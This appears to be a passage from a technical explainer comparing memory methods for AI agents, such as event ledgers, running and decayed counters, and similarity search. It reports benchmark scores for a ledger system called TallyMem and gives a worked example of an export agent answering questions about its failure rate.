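| Random sample with weights | Rates in very large stores where a model must interpret each record | Reading a few hundred records | Each record's chance of selection |
| Event ledger or table | Counts, rates, trends, and first or last dates | Building the table, then one query per question | The right columns and a definition of one event |
| Search for complete coverage | Unexpected questions about plain text | Repeated filtering and reading for every question | No schema, but a way to recognise relevant text |
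| Running counters | The same historical rate, again and again | Almost none | The exact event and its denominator |
| Decayed counters | The current rate | Almost none | The event, the denominator and how quickly the rate may change |
| Probabilities for statements | Deciding which of several conflicting claims is true | Model calls to interpret new evidence | How reliable each source is |
| Similarity search | Examples of what a failure looks like | One search per question | Nothing about rates |

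A ledger can require little compute. TallyMem needed an average of 5.5 model calls to annotate each history and about 1,300 tokens to write the specification for each question. A version that built its ledger without model calls kept much of the benefit. On 630 questions that mostly involved combining events, it scored 64.6%, compared with 66.0% for the full system and 61.9% for Trajectory Memory. The export agent could use this simpler kind of ledger, since its software already records every outcome.

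The methods also work well together. The export agent could keep one ledger row per job, use both pairs of counters for routine questions, and search its memory only for examples. If asked how often the export fails, it could answer that 38 of 1,000 jobs have failed (3.8%), that the recent rate is about 18%, and that most of the failures were timeouts. The answer would still be wrong if the software had not logged some jobs.
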